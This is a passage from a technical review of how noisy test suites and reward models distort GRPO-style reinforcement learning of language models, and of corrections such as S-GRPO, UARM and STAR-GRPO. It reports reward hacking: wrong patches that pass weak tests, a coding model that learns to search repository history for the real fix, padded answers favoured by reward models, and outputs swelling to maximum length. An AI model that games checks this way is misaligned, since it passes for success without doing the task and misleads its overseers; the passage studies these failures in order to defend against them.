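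For code, the checker is a set of tests. A training task usually combines a description of a bug, a reference patch, and tests that fail before the patch and pass after it. The standard validation confirms that the tests behave this way, but not that they would reject a wrong patch. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Arctic-SWE*, audited 17,861 validated tasks from three public datasets by having a language-model agent write plausible wrong patches and run the tests on them. In 5,351 tasks (30%), a wrong patch earned full reward. In one example from Snowflake, the company behind the audit, the task is to rename `EnumMeta` to `EnumType`, but a one-line alias that renames nothing passes all 20 tests.

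Tests can also be too strict. In 1,233 of the audited tasks, the tests required behaviour that was not in the task description. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026) reports a similar audit of 2,265 tasks from the SWE-Gym dataset. In 1,091 of them, the tests rejected a patch that followed the description, and agents from two model families agreed on 963 of these.

These figures count flawed tasks, not wrongly marked answers. An agent looking for a bad patch may find one on a task where the model in training would never write one. The effect on training depends on how often the checker misjudges the model's own answers.

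### What random errors do to the update

Suppose the checker passes each wrong answer with probability $a$ and fails each correct one with probability $b$, whatever else the answer contains. A correct answer then has an expected reward of $1-b$ and a wrong one of $a$. The gap between them shrinks from 1 to $1-a-b$. If the model's true success rate on a prompt is $p$, the expected pass rate is

$$q=a+(1-a-b)\,p,\qquad\text{so}\qquad \nabla_\theta q=(1-a-b)\,\nabla_\theta p.$$

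Without division by the standard deviation, training follows $\nabla_\theta q$. When $a=10\%$ and $b=20\%$, the expected update points in the same direction as it would with an accurate checker, but is 70% as long. The direction stays correct as long as $a+b$ is below 1.

Under GRPO, the errors also change the standard deviation. El Mansouri and colleagues show that in large groups they multiply the expected update by

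$$\kappa=(1-a-b)\,\frac{\sqrt{p(1-p)}}{\sqrt{q(1-q)}}.$$

This factor is the correlation between the checker's verdict and the truth. Its square is the group's reliability. For $a=b=10\%$ it falls quickly on hard prompts:

| True success rate | Pass rate | Share of passed answers that are wrong | $\kappa$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 10% | 0.80 |
| 10% | 18% | 50% | 0.62 |
| 2% | 11.6% | 84% | 0.35 |

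A lone success among eight answers is therefore risky to learn from. Groups with one success come mostly from hard prompts, where many of the passes are checker errors, yet the lone success gets the maximum advantage of $+2.65$. On any given prompt, a lone success is no more likely to be a false positive than any one of four successes. On easy prompts, a lone failure carries the same risk of being a false negative.

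Shen and colleagues measure the damage by adding up how far each advantage in a group moves when one pass turns out to be false. For groups of eight, they report a total of 5.31 with one pass and 3.32 with four, which makes the one-pass total 60% larger. But their formula gives about 3.55 for four passes, so the one-pass total is only about 50% larger.

If the model can't solve a prompt at all, false positives turn unanimous groups into mixed ones. With $a=10\%$, 57% of groups of eight on such a prompt contain at least one pass, and each of these groups produces a full-size update towards an answer that passed by chance.

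### Errors that depend on the answer

The calculation above treats all wrong answers alike. Suppose instead that one type of wrong answer, a trick, always passes, while correct answers pass 80% of the time and other wrong answers never pass. At first the model gives 10% correct answers, 10% trick answers and 80% other wrong answers, so the average reward is 0.18. Before any division by the standard deviation, the average advantage is $+0.62$ for correct answers, $+0.82$ for trick answers and $-0.18$ for the rest. Training makes both correct and trick answers more likely, but the share of trick answers grows faster.

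Now suppose that the other wrong answers have disappeared and the model divides its attempts equally between correct and trick answers. The average reward is 0.90. Correct answers average 0.10 below this and trick answers 0.10 above it, so training makes correct answers less likely. The checker hasn't changed, but its false-positive rate on the model's own answers has risen from 11% to 100%, because the trick is the only wrong answer left. Measuring the error rate before training would not have revealed this.

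Snowflake saw a shortcut spread in this way. Training environments for coding tasks often include the repository's full history, which contains the real fix. In a run with a 9-billion-parameter model, the share of attempts that searched this history rose from about 5% to 99% within 200 steps.

### S-GRPO: less weight where errors matter most

Shen and colleagues propose Stable GRPO, or S-GRPO, which multiplies all the advantages in a group by one weight. They assume that the checker flips every verdict with the same probability $f$, so $a=b=f$. If a share $\hat p$ of the group passed, the estimated true share is

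$$t=\frac{\hat p-f}{1-2f},$$

which they limit to the range from 0 to 1. They choose the weight $w$ that brings the observed advantage $A$ closest, on average, to the advantage $A^*$ that a perfect checker would give. Both have mean zero and variance one, so

$$\mathbb{E}[(wA-A^*)^2]=w^2-2w\,\mathrm{Cov}(A,A^*)+1.$$

The minimum is at $w=\mathrm{Cov}(A,A^*)$. Under this error model, the covariance between the observed and true rewards is $(1-2f)\,t(1-t)$. Dividing by both standard deviations gives

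$$w=(1-2f)\,\frac{\sqrt{t(1-t)}}{\sqrt{\hat p(1-\hat p)}}.$$

This is $\kappa$ again, with the group's own pass rate in place of the true one. S-GRPO thus weights each group by the square root of its estimated reliability. For $f=10\%$ and groups of eight:

| Passed out of 8 | Estimated true share | Weight $w$ | Group's update, GRPO | Group's update, no division | Group's update, S-GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
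| 1 | 3% | 0.42 | 0.66 | 0.44 | 0.35 |
| 2 | 19% | 0.72 | 0.87 | 0.75 | 0.78 |
| 4 | 50% | 0.80 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The last three columns show the size of the update relative to an evenly split group under the same method. At this error rate, S-GRPO weights groups in almost the same way as training without division. The difference grows at $f=15\%$, where a group with one pass gets zero weight because errors alone would produce more passes than that, and a group with seven passes also gets zero weight.

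Shen and colleagues trained three models on 8,500 of the harder MATH problems and averaged accuracy over four benchmarks:

| Model | Assumed $f$ | GRPO | Dr. GRPO | S-GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct | 15% | 46.3% | 47.3% | 49.7% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 15% | 8.3% | 7.6% | 9.8% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 10% | 51.5% | 53.5% | 56.0% |

The Dr. GRPO scores for the two larger models come from other papers. The 7B gain over Dr. GRPO is surprisingly large for two methods that weight groups similarly, so other differences between the runs may explain some of it. The 1.5B comparison is better controlled because all three methods ran under the same settings. However, each score averages a run's three best checkpoints on the test benchmarks, and the paper reports no repeated training runs. Two of the models are from the Qwen family, and *Spurious Rewards* reports that even random rewards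 can raise Qwen models' scores.

In a separate test, Shen and colleagues flipped rewards at random during the first 100 training steps. With 10% of rewards flipped, GRPO learned more slowly than S-GRPO. With 20%, GRPO made no meaningful progress while S-GRPO kept improving. By the derivation above, flipping 20% should slow learning but not stop it, since $1-a-b$ is still 0.6. Extra variance from falsely mixed groups could explain the stall over so few steps. GRPO did not stall in a longer experiment by El Mansouri and colleagues. With 20% false positives and 10% false negatives, it reached 75.7% on GSM8K, compared with 78.4% with exact rewards.

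S-GRPO's main weakness is its assumption that both kinds of error are equally common. One reward model that El Mansouri and colleagues tested passed 2% of wrong answers and failed 39% of correct ones. With those rates, the general formula for $\kappa$ gives a group of eight answers a weight of 0.68 if one passes, 0.46 if four pass and zero if seven pass. A lone success is the most trustworthy result with this checker, but assuming equal error rates would give it the least weight or discard it. Discarding lone successes also removes the groups that methods for hard prompts try to emphasise.

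### Noise-corrected GRPO: restoring the lost signal

El Mansouri and colleagues start from a standard correction for noisy labels. They replace the observed reward $r$ with

$$\hat r=\frac{r-a}{1-a-b}.$$

If the checker passes $a=10\%$ of wrong answers and fails $b=20\%$ of correct ones, the corrected reward is $+1.286$ for a pass and $-0.143$ for a fail. The average reward is then $0.8\times1.286-0.2\times0.143=1$ for a correct answer and $0.1\times1.286-0.9\times0.143=0$ for a wrong one, the same as with a perfect checker.

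Correcting every reward with the same pair of error rates has no effect under GRPO. The correction subtracts the same number from every reward in the group and divides by the same positive number. GRPO then subtracts the group mean, which cancels the shift, and divides by the group's standard deviation, which cancels the scaling, so every advantage is unchanged.

#### What survives without division

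If advantages are not divided by the standard deviation, the correction multiplies each one by $1/(1-a-b)$. El Mansouri and colleagues use one pair of error rates for all prompts, so this factor is the same for every prompt. With AdamW, it mainly changes the balance between the reward and the drift penalty. A factor of 1.7, for example, has roughly the same effect as dividing the penalty's strength by 1.7.

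In their theory, when the drift penalty is fixed, noise lowers the success rate at which training settles, because it weakens the reward relative to the penalty. But a trainer could restore the balance by reducing the penalty, without measuring error rates.

To estimate the reward model's error rates, they set aside 20% of the training data. They left half of the reference solutions intact and put errors into the rest by changing numbers or adding bugs, then counted the reward model's mistakes on each half. For GSM8K, each half had 747 solutions. However, a reference solution with one altered number may look quite unlike the wrong answers that the model being trained writes. Hand-checking a sample of that model's answers would give more relevant rates.

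They then trained two small models without the division, turning each reward model's scores into passes and fails:

| Reward model | $a$ | $b$ | Factor | Qwen3-0.6B | Llama-3.2-1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AceMath-7B-RM (GSM8K) | 2.0% | 39.2% | 1.7 | 70.9% → 73.2% | 52.5% → 59.2% |
| Llama3.1-8B-ORM (GSM8K) | 21.6% | 32.4% | 2.2 | 72.6% → 74.9% | 64.0% → 68.5% |
| RM-Mistral-7B (APPS, code) | 53% | 23.3% | 4.2 | 9.0% → 10.5% | 8.6% → 8.7% |

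The largest gains are 6.7 points in mathematics and 1.5 in code. The corrected models scored higher in all six comparisons, and in all ten on GSM8K with artificial errors. With 40% false positives and 50% false negatives, Qwen3-0.6B rose from 48.4% to 56.3%. But with 10% false positives and 20% false negatives, Llama scored 71.0% with the correction, above the 65.7% it reached with exact rewards. The theory doesn't account for this, because on average the correction only recovers the gradient of exact rewards. The extra 5.3 points must come from something else, such as chance or a useful side effect of the noise. A run with a weaker drift penalty and no correction would show how much of the gains comes from the changed balance between reward and penalty.

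El Mansouri and colleagues turned off clipping in their main experiments. In a 50-step test of the Llama model with the same error rates, ordinary PPO clipping alone raised accuracy from 51.3% to 57.0%. The correction alone raised it slightly more, and using both raised it to 61.0%.

#### What survives with division

For GRPO, El Mansouri and colleagues subtract the group's mean corrected reward, $\bar r$, from each corrected reward, $\hat r_i$, and divide by an estimate of the standard deviation that a perfect checker would give. To estimate the true variance, $p(1-p)$, they take the variance of the corrected rewards and subtract the part that random errors would contribute. With this estimate written as $Z$, the advantage is $(\hat r_i-\bar r)/\sqrt Z$.

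Compared with ordinary GRPO, noise-corrected GRPO multiplies every advantage in the group by about $1/\kappa$, whereas S-GRPO multiplies it by $\kappa$. With 10% errors of each kind and one success in a group of eight, the factor is 0.42 for S-GRPO and about 2.4 for noise-corrected GRPO. Noise-corrected GRPO restores the average size of the update that exact rewards would have given, but it also amplifies the noise. S-GRPO reduces the noise by making the average update smaller.

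The amplification can become extreme. In these experiments, which used groups of five, a group with four passes and one fail has a negative $Z$ under the measured error rates of either mathematics reward model. The method then replaces $Z$ with a small positive constant. A smaller constant produces a larger update, even though the group's rewards contain little usable information.

With artificial errors, the full method raised GRPO's accuracy from 75.7% to 77.9%. With the two mathematics reward models, Qwen3-0.6B improved from 76.5% to 79.1% and from 72.4% to 75.2%. El Mansouri and colleagues also tried the linear correction alone. Algebraically, this should leave GRPO unchanged, but accuracy fell by 3.7 points with one reward model and rose by 0.8 with the other. They take the fall as evidence that the variance adjustment is necessary. Unless the runs differed in some other way, however,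 both changes reflect chance variation in scores, and the larger one exceeds the full method's gain with either reward model.

### Answers that are easy to guess

Wang, Basu and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO*, study false positives from guessing. If the model reaches the answer by reasoning with probability $p_r$ and otherwise guesses correctly with probability $p_g$, its success rate is

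$$p=p_r+(1-p_r)\,p_g.$$

If a model reasons its way to the correct answer 10% of the time ($p_r=10\%$) and otherwise guesses at random among four options, its success rate is 32.5%, and fewer than a third of its successes come from reasoning. GRPO gives a correct guess the same advantage as a correct reasoned answer. Wang and colleagues use the term "spurious advantage" for the part that comes from guessing.

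In the earlier derivation, guessing corresponds to a false-positive rate of $a=p_g$ with $b=0$. With four options, 75% of the gap between reasoned and guessed answers remains, so training still favours reasoning on average. The paper's main example, a single success among 16 answers with an advantage of 3.87, is also uncommon on a four-option question, occurring in about 5% of groups when the model only guesses.

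They argue that the problem extends to ordinary mathematics, because 55.95% of the problems in the MATH training set have answers from a limited range. That category is broad, since it includes every whole number from −100 to 100. Weighting their guess rates by how common each type of answer is gives an average of about 1.5%. They also state that picking at random among the ten most common answers would score 20.6%. That can't be right, because the ten answers would then have to cover 206% of the problems. If the ten answers together cover 20.6% of the problems, a random pick scores about 2%.

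Their remedy, SignBalance, gives every answer marked correct an advantage of $+1$ and every answer marked wrong $-k/(G-k)$, where $k$ of the $G$ answers are marked correct. This is GRPO's advantage multiplied by $\sqrt{k/(G-k)}$, so SignBalance also weights the group as a whole. It makes the group's update proportional to $k/G$. In groups of eight, a group with one correct answer gets 0.25 times the weight of an evenly split group, and a group with seven gets 1.75 times. Linear-R does the reverse, giving more weight to hard prompts. Under SignBalance, a lone correct answer counts for less, but a lone wrong answer among 16 gets an advantage of $-15$, compared with $-3.87$ under GRPO. If that answer was actually correct, SignBalance makes the damage much worse.

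Wang and colleagues trained a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on MATH. SignBalance averaged 36.6% over eight benchmarks, compared with 34.2% for GRPO and 36.3% for DAPO. Accuracy rose by about six points on two multiple-choice tests, SAT-Math and AQuA, and fell by three on MATH-500. With a 3-billion-parameter model, the average rose from 42.8% to 43.8%. These results don't test the explanation well, because the models were trained on MATH, where guesses rarely succeed, and multiple-choice questions appeared only in evaluation. Training on multiple-choice questions and varying the number of options would test it more directly.

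### Repairing the checker

Repairing the checker also works against systematic errors because, unlike a change of weights, it can change which answers pass. Liu, Wang and colleagues tested this with a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model and a training method related to GRPO. They had an agent write stricter tests for 4,889 tasks whose original tests had accepted a wrong patch. The reference patch still had to pass the stricter tests. They then trained one model with the original tests and another with the stricter ones, on the same tasks.

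The model trained with stricter tests scored higher at every checkpoint compared. After 200 steps it solved 59.1% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a standard set of real software bugs, while the model trained with the original tests never exceeded 55.5% in 350 steps. Yet the model with stricter tests appeared to learn less during training. By step 250 it had solved 29.0% of its training tasks in all eight attempts, compared with 40.9% for the other model, but the original tests also accepted patches that didn't fix the bug.

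Snowflake also compared 7,500 tasks that had passed its audit, some with rewritten descriptions, with 7,500 that had failed. It reports that training on the tasks that passed gave better results at all five checkpoints, by 1.3 to 7.5 points. The gain over an ordinary mixture of tasks would probably be smaller, because every task in the other set had failed the audit. Most of the paper's comparisons rest on one training run per condition, but the stricter-tests experiment changes only the checker, so it is more direct evidence than the comparisons of weighting rules.

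Repairing a task takes more work than reweighting and doesn't always succeed. The agent produced usable stricter tests for 92% of the 5,351 tasks whose tests had accepted a wrong patch. Tasks whose tests reject correct patches seem harder to fix. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* describes adding the missing requirement to the task description without giving away the solution, but only 184 of 588 attempts passed the checks for leaks and remaining errors.

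## Using a reward model's confidence in its own scores

Two error rates can summarise a checker's mistakes, but a reward model's are harder to summarise because its score can be nearly exact for one answer and a guess for the next, even within one group. If a trainer knew which scores were guesses, it could reduce the influence of those answers alone, whereas a method such as S-GRPO applies one weight to the whole group. Two recent methods try to adjust for unreliable scores answer by answer. UARM has the reward model predict its own uncertainty, while STAR-GRPO scores every answer twice and checks for disagreement. The evidence for both is thin so far, and neither detects a wrong score when the reward model is confident in it and a second scorer agrees.

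### Why some scores are less certain than others

A reward model learns from a fixed collection of rated answers and has to extrapolate when it scores an answer unlike them, which makes the score less certain. Reinforcement learning makes unfamiliar answers more common, since the policy changes at every step while the reward model usually does not. Scores are also uncertain where annotators gave similar answers very different ratings, and more data of the same kind would not remove that disagreement.

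An ordinary reward model outputs a single score, with no measure of its uncertainty. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) argues that GRPO therefore gives guesses as much weight as well-founded scores. One established remedy is an ensemble, in which several reward models score the same answer and the spread of their scores measures the uncertainty. Pan and colleagues consider this too computationally demanding for large models that have to score every sampled answer during training.

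Language models that grade answers from instructions are also more consistent on some answers than on others. Zheng and colleagues tested this with travel plans, changing only how each plan was presented. For plans for eight travellers, the scores had a variance of 1.10 when the plan was of medium or high quality, but 0.25 when it was poor. Poor plans scored near the bottom of the scale, which left little room for variation. The scores were noisier for the better plans, which a trainer most needs to tell apart.

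### How often noise reverses an advantage

Noise does the most obvious damage when it moves an answer to the wrong side of the group mean, so that training discourages a good answer or encourages a bad one. Take the sign formula of Zheng and colleagues for a group of eight in which true quality and the judge's errors both have a standard deviation of 1. For an answer that is truly one point better than the group's average, the probability of the correct sign is

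$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt{7/8}}\right)=\Phi(1.07)=0.86.$$

The advantage therefore has the wrong sign about 14% of the time. The factor 7/8 appears because the answer's own error also moves the group mean, which cancels an eighth of the noise variance.

Most answers lie closer to the average than this one. An answer half as far away gets the wrong sign 30% of the time. If quality is normally distributed, 25% of all answers in the group get the wrong sign on average, although many of these are so close to the mean that the wrong sign does little harm. An error of one point is realistic for the travel plans, since a variance of 1.10 corresponds to a standard deviation of 1.05.

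Zheng and colleagues call the 86% optimistic for two further reasons. The first is that the formula leaves out the systematic biases of real judges, such as a bias towards long answers. The second is that errors are correlated across answers to the same prompt. This second reason is doubtful, because GRPO subtracts the mean, which removes any error that all the answers share.

Grading each answer several times and averaging the scores reduces only the noise that varies between identical calls. It would not help with Gemini-3-Flash, which gave identical inputs identical scores. When only the presentation changed, its scores for the better eight-traveller plans had a variance of about 1.5 to 1.7.

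Zheng and colleagues instead change how the judge arrives at a score. Their method, DecompR, sets how much each traveller counts before the judge is shown any plan, then has the judge rate the plan for one traveller at a time. For eight travellers, this cut Gemini's presentation variance from 1.57 to 0.75. After GRPO training with DecompR as the reward, a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model scored 7.07 for group utility on held-out tasks, compared with 6.50 after training with an ordinary judge and 6.17 before training. Lower noise may explain only part of that gain, since DecompR also changes how much each traveller's wishes count.

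### What one extreme score does to the others

Suppose a fault adds $\Delta$ points to one answer's reward in a group of $G$. The mean rises by $\Delta/G$. Once $\Delta$ is much larger than the ordinary differences, the standard deviation is about $\Delta\sqrt{G-1}/G$. Dividing each answer's distance from the mean by this gives

$$A_{\text{extreme}}\to\sqrt{G-1},\qquad A_{\text{other}}\to-\frac{1}{\sqrt{G-1}}.$$

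The extreme answer's advantage therefore reaches the cap given earlier, and the other advantages cluster together, at about −0.38 in a group of eight. These are the advantages the group would get if one answer were correct and the other seven equally wrong, so training no longer distinguishes the good answers among those seven from the bad.

A natural repair is to replace the mean with the median, which one extreme score barely moves. *Dual-Channel Robust Group-Relative Policy Optimization via Advantage and Sequence-Weight Estimation* proves that this isn't enough. The divisor still grows with the extreme score, so the other answers stay squeezed together, and if the divisor did not grow, the extreme answer's advantage would have no limit. The paper's method, RoVR-GSPO, also limits each answer's distance $u$ from the centre, using

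$$\frac{u}{\sqrt{1+(u/\kappa)^2}},$$

which is close to $u$ for small distances and never exceeds $\kappa$ in size. It then divides by the root mean square of the limited distances.

The table shows the effect in the earlier example, where four answers have reward 0 and four have reward 1, one of which gains 10 points by mistake. It sets $\kappa=1$ and, for simplicity, uses the median in place of the method's own robust centre.

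| Method | Answer with the fault | Other good answers | Bad answers | Gap between good and bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO without the fault | +1.00 | +1.00 | −1.00 | 2.00 |
| GRPO | +2.62 | −0.21 | −0.50 | 0.28 |
| Median as centre | +2.81 | +0.13 | −0.13 | 0.27 |
| Median and limited distances | +1.82 | +0.82 | −0.82 | 1.64 |

The median restores the correct sign for the other good answers, but only limiting the distances restores most of the contrast.

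The paper repeated this comparison on 5,000 saved groups of 16 answers scored by InternLM2-1.8B-Reward, shifting one score at a time. With the largest shift, GRPO kept 3.6% of the contrast between the unchanged answers, a robust centre alone kept 3.5%, and the full reward correction kept 52%. Even a shift a quarter of that size, at which GRPO kept 14.5%, was 28 times the typical spread within a group. The test therefore shows how the formulas respond when a scorer breaks down, but provides little evidence about the smaller errors that reward models make every day.

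In training, RoVR-GSPO did better than GSPO, the variant of GRPO it builds on, which uses one probability ratio per answer. With the InternLM2 reward, its mean accuracy over five mathematics benchmarks was 3.97 points higher than GSPO's for Qwen3-4B-Base and 1.96 points higher for OLMo-3-7B-Instruct, averaged over three runs. But besides correcting the rewards, RoVR-GSPO changes how the trainer combines the token probabilities. On the Qwen model, the reward correction alone added 1.00 point, two thirds of it from AIME 2025, where the gain equals one extra problem out of 30. The full method also gained 2.08 points with right/wrong rewards, which cannot contain extreme scores of this kind. So there is little evidence yet that protection from extreme scores improves the trained model.

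### UARM: from a prediction interval to a weight

RoVR-GSPO treats all distant scores as equally suspect. Pan and colleagues' uncertainty-aware reward modelling (UARM) aims to spare those that are well founded. Its offline part trains and calibrates the reward model, and its online part changes GRPO's advantages.

#### Predicting a range of ratings

UARM's reward model predicts several quantiles of the rating that an answer would receive. The 90% quantile, for example, is the value that the rating should stay below nine times in ten. To learn the quantile at level $\tau$, training minimises the pinball loss, which for a rating $r$ and a prediction $q$ is

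$$\tau\max(0,r-q)+(1-\tau)\max(0,q-r).$$

At $\tau=0.9$, the loss penalises predicting one point too low nine times as heavily as predicting one point too high, so the best prediction is one that only a tenth of ratings exceed. The median is used as the answer's reward. This training needs numerical ratings, not just a record of which of two answers annotators preferred.

The quantiles divide the scale into bands that should each contain the rating equally often. With 20 bands, any 18 of them should contain it 90% of the time, but an overconfident model makes its bands too narrow. Conformal calibration corrects for this using rated answers that the model hasn't trained on, for which Pan and colleagues set aside 20% of the training data. For each of these answers, the procedure tries the narrowest band, then the narrowest run of two adjacent bands, and so on, until the run contains the true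 rating. It then finds the number of bands that suffices for 90% of the answers, perhaps 19 instead of 18, and uses the narrowest run of that many bands for every new answer. The width of this interval is UARM's measure of uncertainty.

The calibration guarantees that the intervals contain the rating at least 90% of the time on average, if new answers come from the same source as the calibration answers. Coverage can still be below 90% for some kinds of answer. Pan and colleagues also prove a guarantee for individual answers, but it holds only in the limit of infinite calibration data and accurate quantiles.

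#### Adjusting the advantages

During GRPO training, UARM takes these steps for each group:

1. Convert the interval width $\varphi_i$ of each answer into an error variance, $e_i^2=(\varphi_i/z)^2$, where $z=1.645$ for a 90% interval.
2. Average these error variances over the group to get $\overline{e^2}$, and subtract it from the variance of the rewards. What remains, $\sigma_{\text{true}}^2=\max(0,\sigma^2-\overline{e^2})$ plus a tiny constant, estimates the variance of true quality.
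3. Compute the advantage

$$\tilde A_i=\frac{\sigma_{\text{true}}^2}{\sigma_{\text{true}}^2+e_i^2}\cdot\frac{r_i-\mu}{\sigma_{\text{true}}}.$$

The first factor is the reliability of a single answer's score.

The conversion in step 1 appears to omit a factor of 2. A 90% interval of a normal distribution extends 1.645 standard deviations either side of the centre, so its full width is 3.29 standard deviations. Dividing the full width by 1.645 therefore gives twice the standard deviation and four times the variance. The correct calculation divides the half-width, which Pan and colleagues define elsewhere in the paper, by 1.645. If the error variance is the same throughout a group, a true reliability of 0.9 is estimated as 0.6, and any group with a true reliability below 0.75 appears to contain no signal. This would remove the training signal from the group in the sign example, where quality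 and error had equal variance and 86% of typical answers still got the right sign.

The interval also differs slightly from a measure of scoring error, because it covers the rating that one annotator might give, while the reward is the median of those possible ratings. If annotators disagree widely about an answer but the model predicts the median exactly, the interval is wide even though the reward contains no error. UARM then subtracts variance that isn't in the rewards and gives the answer too little weight.

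#### The padded answer

Pan and colleagues illustrate the problem with four answers to a request for a "brief and practical tip". A concise, useful answer scores 8.0. A long answer full of bold type and buzzwords scores 20.0, and the group mean is 9.0. GRPO gives the useful answer an advantage of −0.15 and the padded one +1.66, close to the maximum of 1.73 for a group of four. They say UARM would bring the padded answer's advantage near zero because its interval would be wide, but they don't give the interval widths.

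Their GRPO figures imply a reward variance of about 44, which is enough to try the formula. Suppose the error variance is 1 for each of the other three answers, and vary it for the padded one:

| Error variance of the padded answer | Its advantage | Advantage of the useful answer |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | +1.08 | −0.16 |
| 100 | +0.40 | −0.22 |
| 150 | +0.17 | −0.36 |
| 200 | about 0 | about 0 |

With an error variance of 100, UARM cuts the padded answer's advantage by three quarters, but it increases the penalty on the useful one because it leaves the group mean unweighted. The padded answer still raises the mean to 9.0, so the useful answer still scores below average, and dividing by the smaller $\sigma_{\text{true}}$ makes its advantage more negative. The four advantages also add up to about −2.05 instead of zero, so the update lowers the probability of this prompt's answers overall.

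If one score has an error variance of 200, the average error variance in the group exceeds the variance of the rewards. The estimate of true variance then falls to almost zero, and so does every advantage in the group, including those of the three responses that the reward model scored with high confidence.

Weighting the mean as well would correct the sign. With an error variance of 100, counting each answer towards the mean in proportion to its reliability lowers the mean from 9.0 to about 6.1. The useful answer's advantage becomes about +0.43 and the padded one's about +0.50, and the advantages sum to zero when calculated with unrounded weights.

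#### A weight on whole groups

Pan and colleagues state that their formula reduces to ordinary GRPO when every answer in a group has the same error variance. It does so only up to a factor. In that case $\sigma_{\text{true}}^2+e^2=\sigma^2$, and

$$\tilde A_i=\frac{\sigma_{\text{true}}}{\sigma}\cdot\frac{r_i-\mu}{\sigma}=\sqrt{\text{reliability}}\;A_i,$$

where $A_i$ is the GRPO advantage. The factor is the same for all answers in a group but differs between groups, so UARM also weights whole groups, by the same square root of reliability that S-GRPO uses for right/wrong rewards.

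This may be the most useful part of the method. In the earlier comparison of four groups, removing the division gave the noisy group D as much weight as the reliable group A, because their rewards were equally spread out. If its error variances were right, UARM would multiply the GRPO advantages by 0.95 in the reliable groups A and C and by 0.32 in the noisy groups B and D.

#### What the tests measure

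The published comparison tests only how well the reward model predicts ratings. It uses three datasets of rated answers and, for each method, keeps the half of the test answers with the lowest uncertainty. It then measures $R^2$, the share of the variation in ratings that the predictions explain.

| Dataset | Random half, no uncertainty estimate | Best rival method | UARM |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer | 0.357 | 0.527 | 0.543 |
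| UltraFeedback | 0.563 | 0.770 | 0.794 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 0.850 | 0.955 | 0.985 |

UARM did best on all three and also had the lowest squared and absolute errors. But each method chose its own half of the answers, so a high $R^2$ may reflect better predictions, a better choice of which answers to keep, or a choice of answers whose ratings are easy to predict. The comparison doesn't report how often the intervals contained the true rating, which would test the calibration directly. The test answers also came from the same datasets as the training answers, whereas the method is meant for answers from a changing policy.

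The abstract claims that UARM reduces reward hacking and improves alignment compared with standard GRPO. The experiments don't support either claim, because none of them tests a policy trained with the adjusted advantages. The paper leaves broader tests of online training to future work and acknowledges that the intervals may become less reliable as the policy's answers move away from the calibration data.

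### STAR-GRPO: scoring every answer twice

*STAR-GRPO* (Tian, Li and colleagues, 2026) weights the group's centre as well, and uses information from outside the reward model to identify unreliable scores. Each answer gets a training score and a second score, called the anchor. If the training score is much higher than the anchor, the answer loses influence.

For each answer, let $D_i$ be the training score minus the anchor. The method subtracts a typical difference and divides by a typical spread to get a standardised excess $S_i$. The weight is

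$$w_i=e^{-\lambda\max(0,\;S_i-q)},$$

where $q$ is the excess at which the method starts to lower the weight and $\lambda$ sets how quickly it falls. In the medical experiment described below, scores ran from 0 to 1. An answer kept its full weight if the training score exceeded the anchor by at most 0.16, and had a weight of only 0.07 if it exceeded the anchor by 0.30. An answer that the anchor rates above the training score always keeps its full weight, so the method offers no protection to a good answer that the training score undervalues.

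The weights then enter the advantages at two points. First, they determine how much each answer counts when the method finds the group's centre, using an average that resists extreme values. The spread comes from the whole batch. Second, they scale the advantages:

$$A_i=\bar w\,\frac{w_i}{\sqrt{\tfrac1G\sum_j w_j^2}}\,\phi_i.$$

Here $\phi_i$ is the answer's distance from the centre, compressed to lie between −1 and 1, and $\bar w$ is the average weight in the group. The fraction depends only on the weights' relative sizes, so without $\bar w$ a group in which every weight is 0.2 would get the same update as one in which every weight is 1, rather than a fifth of it. The method skips a group if too little weight remains. In the medical experiment, it skipped groups whose total weight was below 2 out of 16 or that had most of their weight on fewer than about two answers.

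Tian and colleagues work out what happens when seven of eight answers have the same score and one has a higher score with a low weight. The seven are equally good as far as anyone can tell, so ideally they would get no push at all. With a weight of 0.01 for the high-scoring answer, the formulas give:

| Where the weight enters | High-scoring answer | Each of the other seven |
|---|---|---|
| Not at all (GRPO) | +2.65 | −0.38 |
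| After GRPO's normalisation | +0.026 | −0.38 |
| Weighted mean and standard deviation, then again on the advantage | +0.26 | −0.038 |
| STAR-GRPO | at most 0.01 | at most 0.0014 in size |

Applying the weight only at the end suppresses the suspicious answer, but its score still distorts the other answers' advantages. UARM has a similar weakness because its mean is unweighted. Weighting the mean and standard deviation helps the other answers, but it also makes the standard deviation small, and dividing by it restores part of the suspicious high-scoring answer's advantage. STAR-GRPO avoids this by calculating the spread across the whole batch and limiting the distances.

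#### A reward model that reads the wrong text

Language models represent text as numbered tokens, and the same number can stand for different text in different models. In the first experiment, a one-billion-parameter Llama model wrote the answers and a reward model based on Qwen3 scored them. The faulty training score came from passing Llama's token numbers directly to the reward model, which therefore scored different text from what a user would read. For the second score, the trainer converted the answer to text and then to the reward model's own tokens.

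Training with GRPO on the faulty score raised that score from −1.9 to 9.6, above the 8.9 that reference answers received, and the answers grew to the maximum length of 2,048 tokens. STAR-GRPO raised the score of the properly translated text from 3.12 to 4.90, but in this experiment it used this score as the reward and the faulty one only to compute weights. Most of the difference between the methods could therefore come from training on the right score.

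A control run in the paper's appendix supports that explanation. Plain GRPO on the translated score gained 3.24 points in the same number of steps, against STAR-GRPO's 1.78, and late in training its answers averaged 372 tokens instead of 1,881. Tian and colleagues warn that this comparison cannot isolate the effect of the weights, because the two runs averaged the loss differently and each method had only one run. Still, the experiment gives no reason to prefer the weights to just using the better score. The average weight never fell below 0.98, so the weights had little effect.

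#### A medical grader that is too generous

The second experiment is a better test, because both methods trained on the same reward. Qwen3-4B answered medical questions, and GPT-4o-mini graded each answer against a list of criteria. For STAR-GRPO, Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite also graded the answers without seeing the list. Claude-Sonnet-4-6, which played no part in training, judged the results on separate questions from HealthBench-Hard.

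| Measure, on a scale from 0 to 1 | GRPO | STAR-GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| Score from the training grader | 0.564 | 0.549 |
| Score from the independent judge | 0.271 | 0.317 |
| Gap between the two scores | 0.294 | 0.232 |
| Criteria that only the training grader credited | 0.246 | 0.220 |

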